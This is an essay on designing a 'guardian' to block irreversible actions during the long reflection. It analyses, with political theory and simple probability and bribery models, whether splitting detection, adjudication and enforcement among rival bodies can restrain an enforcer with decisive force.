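# Separating detection, adjudication and enforcement in a body that blocks irreversible actions

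## The proposed guardian and its three functions

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what it should aim at. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave the idea its current form. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second phase of a three-phase strategy. In the first phase, humanity reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction, or of another catastrophe that permanently ruins its prospects, is low and stays low. Humanity sets about achieving its potential, which might include settling other star systems, only after the long reflection.

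In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes "a stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity" and can debate what a flourishing society would look like. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries in this state before anyone locks in values or spreads across the stars. Lock-in means that some important feature of the long-term future can no longer change. He favours patience because of past moral errors. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 defence of the idea, extends this reasoning to space, arguing that settlers a few hundred years ago might have carried slavery across the galaxy and that settlers today might carry factory farming.

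Not everything would have to stop during the reflection. Ord asks that people be confident in the broad shape of their goal before each step that could fix a large part of the future. For options that would close off many others, such as deliberate extinction, he leans towards delaying them or requiring a large supermajority instead of banning them permanently.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates of how long the reflection would last that run from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years". The longer it lasts, the harder it is to protect. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, notes that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees catastrophe if it never falls, and the same arithmetic applies to the reflection. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody takes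 an irreversible step, the chance of avoiding any such step is about 90% over a century, 37% over a thousand years, and 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand years.

Recent versions of the long reflection are shorter and looser. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, treats the long reflection as one candidate for a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with something as modest as a one-month pause on frontier AI development, which decision-makers could extend if they needed more time. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and argues that AI-assisted thinking might fit a thousand years' progress into a few years. A shorter period makes the protector's job easier but still necessary, because somebody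 can launch an irreversible project in the third year of a five-year reflection.

### Defectors, and the objection to stopping them

Some people will object to the agreement to wait because their moral views imply that every year of delay wastes resources on a cosmic scale. Others will want the resources for themselves, or will see that they are losing the debate and decide to leave it. Ord writes about what "we" truly desire, and *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on his book, asks who "we" are, since a process that prizes reflectiveness may exclude the values of less reflective people. Those people would have no obvious reason to respect its timetable.

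Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that if being first to the galaxy is worth more to a group than its share of the benefits of waiting, breaking the reflection is selfishly rational, much as building nuclear weapons may have been rational for the Allies when they feared that the Axis would build them first. Let G be what a group expects to gain by going first, S what it expects to receive if the reflection runs to its end, and p the chance that it does. The group breaks the reflection when G > pS. Each group that looks likely to do so lowers p for all the others, which tempts groups that would otherwise have waited.

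Stocker concludes that everybody would know that the chance of completion is zero. That is too strong, because a group that regards an early launch as a disaster gains nothing from one, whatever the value of p. But the argument needs only one capable group.

So the reflection needs an authority that stops such groups. Call it the guardian, and suppose that its charter lets it block irreversible actions and do nothing else. This restriction is there to keep the guardian from becoming a government, but it has a cost that Stocker's reasoning brings out. Let q be the chance that the guardian stops an attempt, and L what the group loses when that happens. A group that fails goes back to waiting with everyone else, so it tries whenever

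(1 − q)(G − pS) > qL.

If the guardian only blocks and never punishes, L is little more than the value of the wasted hardware. At L = 0, a failed attempt loses nothing, so the inequality holds for every q below 1, provided the group was tempted to begin with. With G at 10, pS at 1 and hardware worth 1, the guardian has to stop nine attempts in ten before waiting becomes the better choice. A penalty of 9 would lower that to five in ten. A guardian that may not punish therefore gets very little deterrence and has to rely on intercepting people, which takes a lot of force.

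One critic, Stocker, thinks that preventing groups from following their own rational self-interest would require authoritarian political institutions. Humanity could then begin the long reflection only after making some of the decisions that the reflection is supposed to examine. He also argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a hegemon with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that one would want to reflect before deciding whether to create either. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry, *Long reflection*, argues more generally that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open trade off against each other everywhere, so it may be a mistake to treat them as two stages.

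Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small local choices together produce changes that a society could undo only with enormous difficulty. Preventing that sort of change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would amount to world government. He also expects people to get used to it, since those raised in a static world of moral discussion may come to think such a world proper. If ending it requires a strong consensus, any small group can keep it going. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book, Hanson adds that central powers strong enough to protect a long reflection could themselves fix values permanently, and complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

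MacAskill recognizes part of the problem in his "lock-in paradox", in which humanity has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His institutional proposals are thin, though, and some would give a guardian a great deal to do. He wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, and suggests that this could require international rules against any country becoming too populous. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the restrictions, raises the problem of how to enforce a population ceiling without atrocities when the growth comes from births. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar point about economic growth. At 3% a year the economy would be roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, so a reflection meant to prepare for change on that scale would first have to block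 even modest growth, and they wonder whether it would need bans on space settlement and AI development. They prefer to rely on markets and democratic institutions.

Hanson's argument about small cumulative choices is strongest against a guardian with a broad mandate. A guardian that may only block discrete, deliberate and irreversible acts could leave fashion, migration and ordinary economic growth alone. However, it would not guard against slow drift, which may close off as much of the future as any single act. Irreversibility is also hard to define, because very little is strictly impossible to reverse given unlimited cost and effort. An irreversible action therefore has to mean one that later generations could not undo, or could undo only at prohibitive cost, and somebody must decide what counts as prohibitive.

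A narrow mandate does not limit the guardian's force. The guardian must still be able to beat the best-armed group that wants to defect, and it could use that same force for other purposes. It could also become permanent without planning to. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure twenty more, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He is describing a world government, but a guardian that began as a temporary safeguard could entrench itself in the same way. Groups that expect strong enforcement also have a reason to act before it arrives. But weakening the guardian is dangerous too, because groups may then have a reason to disarm their more dangerous neighbours themselves.

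These writers name the enforcement problem, but none of them designs an institution to deal with it. One obvious candidate is to split the guardian into three independent bodies for detection, adjudication and enforcement, so that the body that uses force does not decide when or against whom to use it. No published design for such a guardian appears to exist. The relevant work comes from constitutional theory, political economy and the history of institutions, and was written with courts, armies and parliaments in mind.

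### Three bodies and ninety days

Suppose a group is preparing to launch self-replicating probes, small spacecraft that travel to another star system, mine material there, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. If every probe builds two copies, the thirty-seventh generation will outnumber the hundred billion or so stars in the Milky Way. Nobody can recall the probes after launch, and a pursuer that leaves later at the same speed never catches up. The guardian learns of the plan ninety days before launch.

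In the divided guardian, the monitor is the body that watches for irreversible actions, and it is the first to learn of a planned probe launch. It produces a report on who is building the probes, where, when they mean to launch, what the probes can do, and how confident the analysts are.

The report goes to the adjudicator, which issues a ruling on whether the action is irreversible and must be blocked. The adjudicator may hear the group's side. If the engineers claim that the probes will stop copying themselves after three generations, for example, the adjudicator has to decide whether to believe them.

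If the ruling is to block, the adjudicator sends an order to the enforcer, the body that physically or economically stops the action. The enforcer might disable the launch site, cut off the supply of propellant or freeze the group's funds. The ruling is a finding about what the probes are, while the order sets out what the enforcer may do to the people building them, and for how long. It helps to keep the two separate because an enforcer could accept every word of the ruling and still far exceed the order, for instance by occupying the launch site and never leaving.

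Each body can fail by doing too little or by doing too much.

| Body | What it passes on | Failure by doing too little | Failure by doing too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A report to the adjudicator | Silence: it misses the probes, or sees them and says nothing | False alarm: it reports a harmless survey craft as a self-replicating probe |
| Adjudicator | A ruling and, if the ruling is to block, an order to the enforcer | Wrongly permitting: it accepts a false assurance that the copying will stop | Wrongly blocking: it forbids a craft that its owners could recall |
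| Enforcer | Nothing: it carries out the order | Dereliction: it ignores the order and the probes leave | Usurpation: it acts without a ruling, or beyond the order |

In a wider sense, any body that fails to do its job is guilty of dereliction, and any body that acts without the authorisation it needs is guilty of usurpation. If an adjudicator took no action on the report until day ninety-one, the probes would be just as far away, and the adjudicator would be guilty of dereliction.

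The two columns of failures differ in severity. If the guardian does too little and the probes leave, the loss is permanent. A false alarm or a wrongful block usually causes only a delay, because the group can launch next year if the adjudicator changes its mind. Repeated delays can become permanent, though, as Hanson's worry about a regime that never ends suggests. Usurpation is worse than a delay from the start. An enforcer that takes over the launch site may also take over the probes and the people who know how to launch them. Its seizure of power could itself be an irreversible action that nobody is left to block.

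Under its charter, the guardian stops a launch only if all three bodies act. The probability of this is m × a × e, where m is the chance that the monitor reports a real threat, a is the chance that the adjudicator then rules to block it, and e is the chance that the enforcer then obeys. If each chance is 0.95, the product is about 0.86, so the guardian lets through about one launch in seven. Any one body can reduce the probability to zero by refusing to act.

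The same chain protects harmless projects, because the guardian blocks one only if the monitor raises a false alarm, the adjudicator wrongly upholds it and the enforcer obeys. If the monitor and adjudicator each have a 5% chance of making these errors, and the enforcer again obeys 95% of the time, the guardian blocks about one harmless project in 420. Real bodies would block more, because the adjudicator works largely from the monitor's evidence and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

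The calculation changes if the enforcer has decisive force, meaning that it can get its way against the combined resistance of the other bodies. Such an enforcer can act without a report or a ruling, so the chance of usurpation must be counted separately, and good conduct by the monitor and the adjudicator does not reduce it. Each of the three bodies can stop the guardian from acting, but only the enforcer can take the guardian's place. A monitor or an adjudicator that tried to act alone could only issue a report or a ruling, with nobody to carry it out.

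Decisive force is relative. A few hundred soldiers have it over a monitor that runs telescopes and an adjudicator that runs a courtroom, if nobody outside will come to their defense. This requires much less power than the "uncontested military and economic dominance" that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where AI systems could preserve the dominant institution's goals for millions of years. Goldstein and Salib observe that no institution in history has had that kind of dominance, but this is less reassuring here because the enforcer must match the strongest likely defector. If a major state backs the group with the probes, an enforcer strong enough to stop the launch could easily overpower the monitor and the adjudicator.

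Usurpation will not always look like a coup, either. Suppose that on day eighty-five the adjudicator is still hearing experts on whether the probes will really stop copying themselves. The enforcer's commander believes they will not, and she can disable the launch site that night. The probes may leave if she waits, but if she acts and turns out to be right, many people will thank her, and the next commander will know that the enforcer can act without a ruling.

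There are five positions on whether a three-way split can survive an enforcer with decisive force. The most hopeful is that bodies with rival interests will watch and restrain one another, so splitting the functions makes the guardian safe enough to build. A bleaker view is that whoever commands the force will come to control the monitor and the adjudicator too, whatever the charter provides. A third position, in reply, is that the enforcer depends on others more than its weapons suggest, because it needs people who agree to obey and information about where to aim. A fourth is that the force should be divided among several commands so that no enforcer has decisive force. The fifth is that one body should hold all three functions, because a divided guardian may still be arguing when the ninety days run out.

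## The case for splitting the functions among rival bodies

The hope that rival bodies will restrain one another comes from eighteenth-century constitutional thought. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu wrote that there is no liberty when the same person or body both makes the laws and executes them. He was just as worried about joining the power to judge with the power to execute, because the judge "might behave with all the violence of an oppressor". A commander who ruled on the probes herself and then disabled the launch site would hold both of these powers.

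James Madison took up the idea in *The Federalist*, a series of essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed United States Constitution. In Federalist 47 he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people holding them were elected. But he allowed the branches some involvement in each other's work, because he read Montesquieu as objecting only when one branch held the whole power of another. Madison would therefore have accepted an adjudicator that inspects the monitor's raw data, or a monitor that watches the enforcer.

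In Federalist 48, Madison argued that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", fail if nothing else backs them up. One of his examples resembles a guardian's monitor. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 created a Council of Censors to report on whether the branches of government had kept within their powers. When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had flagrantly violated the constitution. Madison wrote in Federalist 50 that some of the council's leading members had served in the government they were reviewing, that the council split into two hostile parties, and that he had never heard of its findings changing what the legislature did.

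Madison's remedy, in Federalist 51, is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include appointments and salaries that the other branches do not control. (He also wanted to divide any branch likely to overpower the rest, which in his day meant the legislature.) The motive is ambition. A judge whose importance depends on her court's will defend the court out of self-interest, so nobody has to rely on her virtue. In the guardian, an adjudicator whose standing depends on people waiting for its rulings has a reason to protest if the enforcer acts without a ruling on day eighty-five.

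### Functions, power and checks

In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that this tradition conflates several principles. One, the separation of functions, treats making a rule, judging a case under it and enforcing the judgment as different kinds of work. Another, the dispersal of power, keeps any person or group from holding too much power of any kind. A third, checks and balances, makes one body's action depend on another's agreement.

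An institution can have one of these without the others. Waldron gives the example of the Diplock courts in Northern Ireland, where a single judge often tried criminal cases without a jury during the Troubles. The judge wrote out the directions he would have given a jury, made separate findings of fact, and only then passed sentence. He kept the functions apart although he held all the power himself. Two identical police forces in neighbouring districts would disperse power without separating any functions.

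The divided guardian separates functions completely and gives each body a veto over blocking. But if the enforcer has decisive force, the guardian barely disperses power. Much of the reassurance people find in the phrase "separation of powers" comes from dispersal, which limits the damage any one official can do and gives citizens another office to turn to when one fails them. If the guardian wrongly blocks a project, its engineers have only one adjudicator to appeal to, while a single enforcer occupies their launch site.

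Waldron also complains that Montesquieu barely argues for separating functions. Much of Montesquieu's argument is just that joining two powers is bad because it joins them. John Locke had a better argument in the seventeenth century. Lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason not to make oppressive ones, but they lose that reason if they also control enforcement and can exempt themselves. Waldron adds that before officials use force against someone, a legislature should have made a general rule without that person in mind, and a court should have held a hearing on whether the rule covers the case. His example is Voltaire, who was thrashed by a nobleman's servants and then sent to the Bastille for complaining. Even if Voltaire had deserved the thrashing, Waldron would want a statute and a hearing to come first.

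The three-body design has no body to make general rules, such as one setting the threshold at which the cost of undoing an action becomes prohibitive. If the adjudicator sets that threshold for the first time in the probe case, it is in effect writing a law against one group. Locke's worry also applies, because judges whose home country has its own space programme could set the threshold just above whatever that country plans to do. Either the charter or a fourth, rule-making body therefore has to set the threshold before any project comes up, and it has to bind the states that appoint the judges.

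### Bribing separate officials

Economists have made Madison's case more precise. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study regulatory capture, in which a firm gets its regulators to serve it instead of the public. They assume that regulators will take a large enough bribe, and show that splitting regulatory tasks among several regulators can still help limit capture.

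The argument depends on what each regulator knows. Suppose one inspector examines the probes' propulsion and another their copying software, and each either finds a fault or finds nothing. The group would pay the propulsion inspector 10 to hide a fault if the other inspector has found nothing, but only 4 if the other has already reported a fault that will delay the launch anyway. An inspector who examined everything would know which situation she was in and could ask for the full amount. One who sees only the propulsion has to ask for 4 if she wants to be certain that the group will accept. The guardian can then keep her honest by paying her slightly more than 4 for reporting a fault, whereas an inspector who saw everything might require slightly more than 10.

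The result depends on inspectors making such safe offers, as Laffont and Martimort acknowledge. An inspector who asks for 10, knowing that the group will sometimes refuse, is more expensive to keep honest. The inspectors must also be unable to share information, which may be difficult to arrange in a small agency where they see each other regularly.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, a firm runs a dangerous activity, and the state can inspect it before an accident, investigate after one, or do both. They assume that the cost of making a secret payment rises faster than the payment itself. If hiding a bribe costs the square of its size, for example, one payment of 6 costs 36 to hide, but three payments of 2 cost only 12. An agency that deals with the firm both before and after an accident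 has more chances to take small payments. With a separate investigator, the firm and the first inspector can exchange money only when the investigator will not discover it, so their deal becomes more expensive.

Canada's Department of Transport once investigated air crashes while also setting safety standards, operating airports, and licensing carriers and crews. The government later gave the investigations to an independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The United States Department of Energy did the opposite by merging its safety policy and safety oversight offices, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise. In the guardian's case, a separate investigator could punish an analyst who took money to keep quiet about the probes. The threat of punishment might deter analysts from taking bribes, but an investigation that starts after the launch cannot bring the probes back.

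These models support having two monitors more strongly than they support having a monitor, an adjudicator and an enforcer. If either of two monitors can report the probes, the group has to bribe both. Splitting the guardian into three bodies makes wrongful permission cheaper to buy, because any one of them can let the probes leave. The group has to bribe only the cheapest, and corrupt officials in different bodies would compete to sell the same thing. The split does make wrongful blocking harder, since someone who wants the guardian to block a harmless rival has to corrupt or deceive all three.

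Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds that separating corruptible regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large, as settling another star system certainly would be. But separation can also increase bribery. Hiriart and colleagues discuss a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so the firm faces excessive demands. The guardian would have this problem if every spacecraft needed a permit from all three bodies, because each could withhold its permit until it was paid. This is a good reason to let projects go ahead unless the guardian blocks them.

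Checks can also make officials cheaper to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that an unchecked president can already take what he wants and carry out his own policies, so a rich lobby has little to offer him. Once checks limit what he can take for himself, a modest bribe becomes attractive. In the paper's model, poor voters may therefore prefer an unchecked president who steals a little to a checked one whom the rich can buy. The paper's examples are the referendums in which 72% of voters in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009 approved constitutions that strengthened the president. Those voters may simply have liked their presidents, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they confirm it. Still, a guardian that has to last for centuries needs well-paid officials with something to lose. It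 also has to expect that people who suspect rich launchers of bribing the adjudicator may ask the enforcer to act without one.

### When one faction holds all three bodies

Suppose each of the three bodies has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, and all three must take part to deliberately block a harmless project. If their corruption is independent, the probability of such abuse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a single body with the same chance of corruption held all three functions, the probability would be 0.1, so splitting them makes abuse a hundred times less likely.

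Now suppose there is also a 0.05 chance that one faction captures all three bodies. The probability of abuse becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

about fifty times higher than before. For a fair comparison, the single body should face the faction as well, which gives it a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Splitting the guardian then removes about two-thirds of the risk, where it had seemed to remove 99% of it.

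The reformer's priority also shifts to preventing common capture. Halving each body's own chance of corruption, from 0.1 to 0.05, lowers the total only from 0.0510 to 0.0501. Reducing the chance of common capture from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the total to 0.011. Adding a fourth or fifth body would barely lower the total, because the 0.05 chance of the faction capturing them all would remain.

Political parties are the familiar example of such a faction. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, whom Waldron cites, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that competition between the American president and Congress depends heavily on whether the same party controls both. When it does, members of Congress may help the president instead of checking him. A long reflection would probably produce parties of its own, including one eager to settle the galaxy and one opposed to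 ever settling it. Hanson expects people to grow attached to a static world, so the second party could become very large. An analyst, a judge and a commander who all belong to it might see one another as allies even though they work for separate bodies.

Madison's rules on appointments and salaries are the obvious defence. Different groups of states, or different electorates, could choose the leaders of each body. Staggered terms would prevent all the posts from being filled during one surge of public feeling, and a ban on moving between bodies would stop judges from favouring the enforcer in the hope of a job there. Each body could have its own endowment, so that no treasury could cut the adjudicator's funding while still paying for the enforcer's fleet. These rules would not exclude a faction that is popular everywhere. If most people in most countries come to believe that all space travel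 is wicked, honest appointments will still produce three bodies that share that belief.

Some newer constitutions address the same problem differently. South Africa, Kenya, Nepal and Sri Lanka have constitutional protections for independent bodies such as electoral and human rights commissions, and the rules for choosing their members often give opposition parties a substantial say. Some constitutional lawyers call these guarantor institutions, because each exists to guarantee a particular rule that powerful people both want to break and can break. Members are expected to have political views, and the appointment rules are meant to prevent a single party from supplying all the members. In the guardian, that could mean reserving seats in each body for people who want the reflection to end soon.

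Abuse can also succeed with fewer than three corrupt bodies. Suppose a corrupt monitor forges evidence against a harmless project, an honest adjudicator believes the forgery three times in ten, and the enforcer obeys any order that looks valid. Leaving common capture aside, the probability of a wrongful block is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.037, or thirty-seven times the original figure, even though each body's chance of being corrupt is still 0.1. The way to lower this probability is to make the adjudicator harder to fool, which requires someone with a reason to attack the evidence.

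### Three bodies that all want to block

Madison assumed that officials would have conflicting ambitions. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) make this an explicit condition in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They argue that separation protects voters when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and neither can make policy without the other's agreement.

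Taxing and spending show why both conditions matter. If a president and a legislature can each draw money from the treasury without the other's consent, each will take too much, because the other bears part of the cost. Economists call this a common-pool problem, and *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a companion paper by the same three economists, warns that it can make separation harmful. The incentives change if the president sets the tax rate, the legislature decides who gets the money, and neither can act alone. The president then has little reason to set a high tax if the legislature will keep the surplus, so he holds it down. Voters benefit from the lower tax, and they also get more information from two rivals than from one ruler.

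The guardian meets the condition about agreement, since a block requires all three bodies. It may well not meet the condition about conflict. A monitor that raises many alarms can ask for more telescopes, an adjudicator becomes more important as its docket grows, and an enforcer needs launches to stop in order to justify its fleet. Officials also risk more blame for letting the probes go, which everyone will remember, than for a wrongful block, which leaves a group of angry engineers and a spacecraft that nobody sees fly. Requiring three bodies to agree is a weak safeguard if all three favor blocking. It may even create a common-pool problem, since every alarm helps each body ask for money and none of them bears the loss of the project.

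Officials also have ambitions unrelated to their institution. A judge who hopes to be a minister in her home country may care more about pleasing its government than about the adjudicator's authority. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have criticized Madison's scheme of countervailing ambition, and Waldron calls their critique "devastating" even though he defends the separation of functions.

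One response is to make a body pay for its mistakes. Suppose each block brings the enforcer prestige and funding worth 2, but it must pay 9 in compensation if a later review finds the project was harmless. It will then refuse to block any project that it thinks has more than a two in nine (about 22%) chance of being harmless. An enforcer that is 75% sure the probes will never stop copying themselves would therefore let them leave. Lower compensation would make it more willing to block, but would do little to help the owners of harmless projects.

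A permanent advocate for the people whose projects the guardian wants to block seems a better solution. She would have access to the monitor's evidence and money to hire her own experts. Her career would depend on exposing bad cases, which would introduce the opposing interest that the three bodies lack, but she would have no power to stop the enforcer from carrying out a ruling. If her questioning reduced the adjudicator's chance of believing a forgery from three in ten to one in ten, the probability of a wrongful block in the earlier example would fall from 0.037 to 0.019.

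*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a hearing that works similarly. The regulator may side with the industry, and the hearing gives advocacy groups a chance to change the proposed rule before it takes effect. How much this helps depends partly on how effective the groups are as watchdogs. Unlike these groups, which oppose an industry that has captured its regulator, the guardian's advocate would oppose officials who are too inclined to block, so she would often be on the industry's side.

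That gives the industry a reason to try to influence her. A rich group could promise her a job after she leaves office, so the charter would have to forbid it. Rich groups will hire good lawyers anyway, so she is most useful to small groups that can't and to everyone else who would lose something if the guardian blocked too much. She should be able to make the adjudicator re-examine old blocks every few years, because the original owners of the blocked projects may have gone bankrupt or died. But her appeals should not suspend a block, because she could then let a dangerous launch go ahead by prolonging an appeal until day ninety-one.

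### Defending a body against the others

Suppose the bodies do have conflicting ambitions, and the enforcer stays at the launch site after its order expires. The other bodies have a motive to resist but may have no lawful way to do it. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers* (2014), studies how the branches of the American government act in such disputes when they do not wait for a court. He borrows from international law the idea of a countermeasure, an act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to another party's wrong.

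One of Pozen's examples is from January 2012. The Senate was holding brief formal sessions during its holiday to prevent President Obama from making recess appointments, which do not need the Senate's approval. He made several anyway, to a consumer protection agency and to the National Labor Relations Board. The administration complained that Republican senators were refusing to confirm anyone to lead the consumer agency because they did not want it to operate. Pozen suggests, without insisting on it, that the president could be seen as trying to repair a constitutional order that the senators had damaged, though a hostile reading is that he was ignoring a limit on his power. The Supreme Court unanimously held the labor board appointments invalid in June 2014, almost two and a half years after Obama made them.

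The enforcer's commander could defend disabling the launch site on day eighty-five by saying that the adjudicator's delay was the real wrong and that she was only correcting it. Pozen considers countermeasures inescapable and valuable, but he warns that they invite mistakes, abuse and cycles of retaliation. He argues that unwritten conventions already restrain the American branches when they retaliate. A new guardian would have no such conventions, so its charter would have to specify which countermeasures each body may use, and against what.

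The choice of sanction matters more for a guardian than for most governments, because a second group could launch its own probes while the guardian's bodies are in dispute. The most obvious sanctions against a disobedient enforcer are for the monitor to stop sending it reports and for the adjudicator to stop issuing orders. Either would normally be dereliction of duty. International law requires countermeasures to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. By that standard, the monitor should keep reporting threats and act against the enforcer in other ways, such as publishing evidence that it has overstayed its order. The adjudicator could declare the occupation unlawful, freeze the commander's salary or appoint her deputy in her place. These measures put pressure on the people responsible and leave the guardian able to stop the next launch.

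Guarantor institutions suggest a further protection. A court usually depends on others to carry out its decisions, but many guarantor institutions can also do practical work. An electoral commission, for example, counts the ballots and announces who won. The adjudicator could similarly have its own inspectors, communications network and payroll office. It could then check for itself whether the enforcer had left the launch site, announce what it found and stop the commander's pay. It could also dismiss the commander, but if she refused to go, only the soldiers under her command would be equipped to remove her.

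## The case that whoever commands force controls the other bodies

If nobody can remove the commander, she obeys only because she chooses to. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that divided governments always have this weakness. Chapter 18 of his *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, lists the powers that a sovereign must keep together, including judging disputes, raising money, appointing officials and commanding the armed forces, which he calls the militia. A sovereign who gives away the militia "retains the judicature in vain", because nobody will carry out the judgments. Command of the militia also "maketh him that hath it sovereign", even if no document gives him that title.

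Hobbes also had little faith in charters, because he thought covenants were "but words and breath" without force behind them. Suppose the adjudicator announces that the enforcer's order to occupy the launch site expired yesterday, and the commander replies that the order had no end date. The charter gives the adjudicator authority to settle such questions, but the commander can dispute that authority too. When subjects accuse a ruler of breaking his agreement with them, Hobbes writes, no judge can decide the matter and it "returns therefore to the sword again".

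In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that one of the diseases that kill a state is the belief that sovereign power can be divided. One of his examples is a government in which one man commands the forces, an assembly raises the money, and laws need the consent of both and of a third party. He regards this as three independent factions rather than one commonwealth.

Hobbes was arguing for an undivided sovereign, but a reader can accept his point about the militia without wanting one. He also raises an objection to it in the same passage of chapter 18, when he writes that the militia is in vain if the sovereign gives away the power to raise money. Soldiers therefore need a treasurer much as judges need soldiers. But soldiers are less dependent, because an unpaid army can rob the treasurer, whereas judges cannot enforce their own judgments.

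Alexander Hamilton conceded much of this in Federalist 78 (1788), where he defended the proposed federal courts. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective. Hamilton meant this as reassurance, because courts this weak could not threaten the people's general liberty as long as they stayed separate from the other two branches. It is less reassuring in a guardian, because an adjudicator this weak will not stop an enforcer who tyrannises people. American judges can also hope that Congress, which controls the money, will side with them against the executive. The guardian's adjudicator has no such ally unless the charter puts the enforcer's funding outside the enforcer's control.

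### The arithmetic when the enforcer can act alone

The earlier probability of 0.001 for deliberate abuse applies only if all three bodies must take part. If the enforcer can act without a ruling, the other two bodies can't stop a corrupt enforcer by being honest, and the probability rises to the enforcer's own 0.1. Including the chance that one faction captures all three bodies raises it to 0.145, the same as for a single body that holds all three functions.

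The split guardian can even do worse. A corrupt monitor can still obtain an order for an honest enforcer to carry out, which, leaving the faction aside, had a probability of 0.037 in the earlier example. The total is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.037 ≈ 0.133,

compared with 0.1 for the single body. The permanent advocate who roughly halved the 0.037, to 0.019, lowers this total only to about 0.117. Halving the enforcer's own chance of corruption would lower it to about 0.085.

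A reformer should therefore begin with the enforcer. But the 0.1 can vary with the situation, because a commander who would obey the adjudicator in one case might defy it in another, depending on what she could gain or lose and how likely she was to get away with it.

### When obedience pays

Suppose that obeying the adjudicator is worth 40 to the enforcer, successful defiance is worth 100, and failed defiance is worth −50. If defiance fails with probability p, its average value is

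100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p.

The enforcer obeys if this is no more than 40, which means that p must be at least 0.4. More generally, if obedience is worth O, successful defiance W, and failure costs F, the enforcer obeys when

p ≥ (W − O) / (W + F).

The table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Value | What it stands for in the guardian | Lower value, and the p needed for obedience | Higher value, and the p needed for obedience |
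|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience, 40 | Pay, pensions, public respect, belief in the charter | 10: p of 0.60 | 70: p of 0.20 |
| Successful defiance, 100 | Control of the launch site and the probes, or the satisfaction of stopping a launch that the adjudicator would have allowed | 60: p of 0.18 | 200: p of 0.64 |
| Cost of failed defiance, 50 | Dismissal, prison, disgrace | 0: p of 0.60 | 200: p of 0.20 |

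The prize for successful defiance is unusually large here. An enforcer that seizes the probes may get the first claim on other star systems, whereas a general who overthrows an ordinary government gets a country. If W were 1,000, defiance would have to fail at least 91% of the time for the enforcer to obey. A commander who believes that the probes will ruin the future, and that the adjudicator is about to let them leave, may value defiance more than a greedy commander would.

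Punishment and pay can substitute for each other. In the table, raising the penalty for failure by 150 has the same effect as raising the value of obedience by 30. But the guardian can punish an enforcer only if its defiance fails. If p is 0.1, defiance is worth 85, and quadrupling the penalty from 50 to 200 reduces that only to 70, still well above the 40 from obedience. To get obedience through pay alone, the guardian would have to raise the value of obedience from 40 to 85.

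When the enforcer has decisive force, p (the chance that a seizure fails) is low because the other two bodies cannot defeat it. Any remaining chance of failure has to come from elsewhere, such as soldiers who refuse to take part or an enforcer that doesn't know where to aim. If p were zero, the enforcer would obey only if obedience were worth at least as much to it as a successful seizure.

A guardian that lasts for centuries will have many commanders, and a small chance of defiance under each adds up over time, just as a small yearly risk of a launch does. Its charter therefore has to work for the most tempted commander as well as the typical one.

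### Guarding the guards

Punishing a commander takes somebody strong enough to do it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discusses this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who mocked husbands for setting guards they could not trust over their wives. Hurwicz contrasts Juvenal with Plato, who has a character in the *Republic* say it is absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

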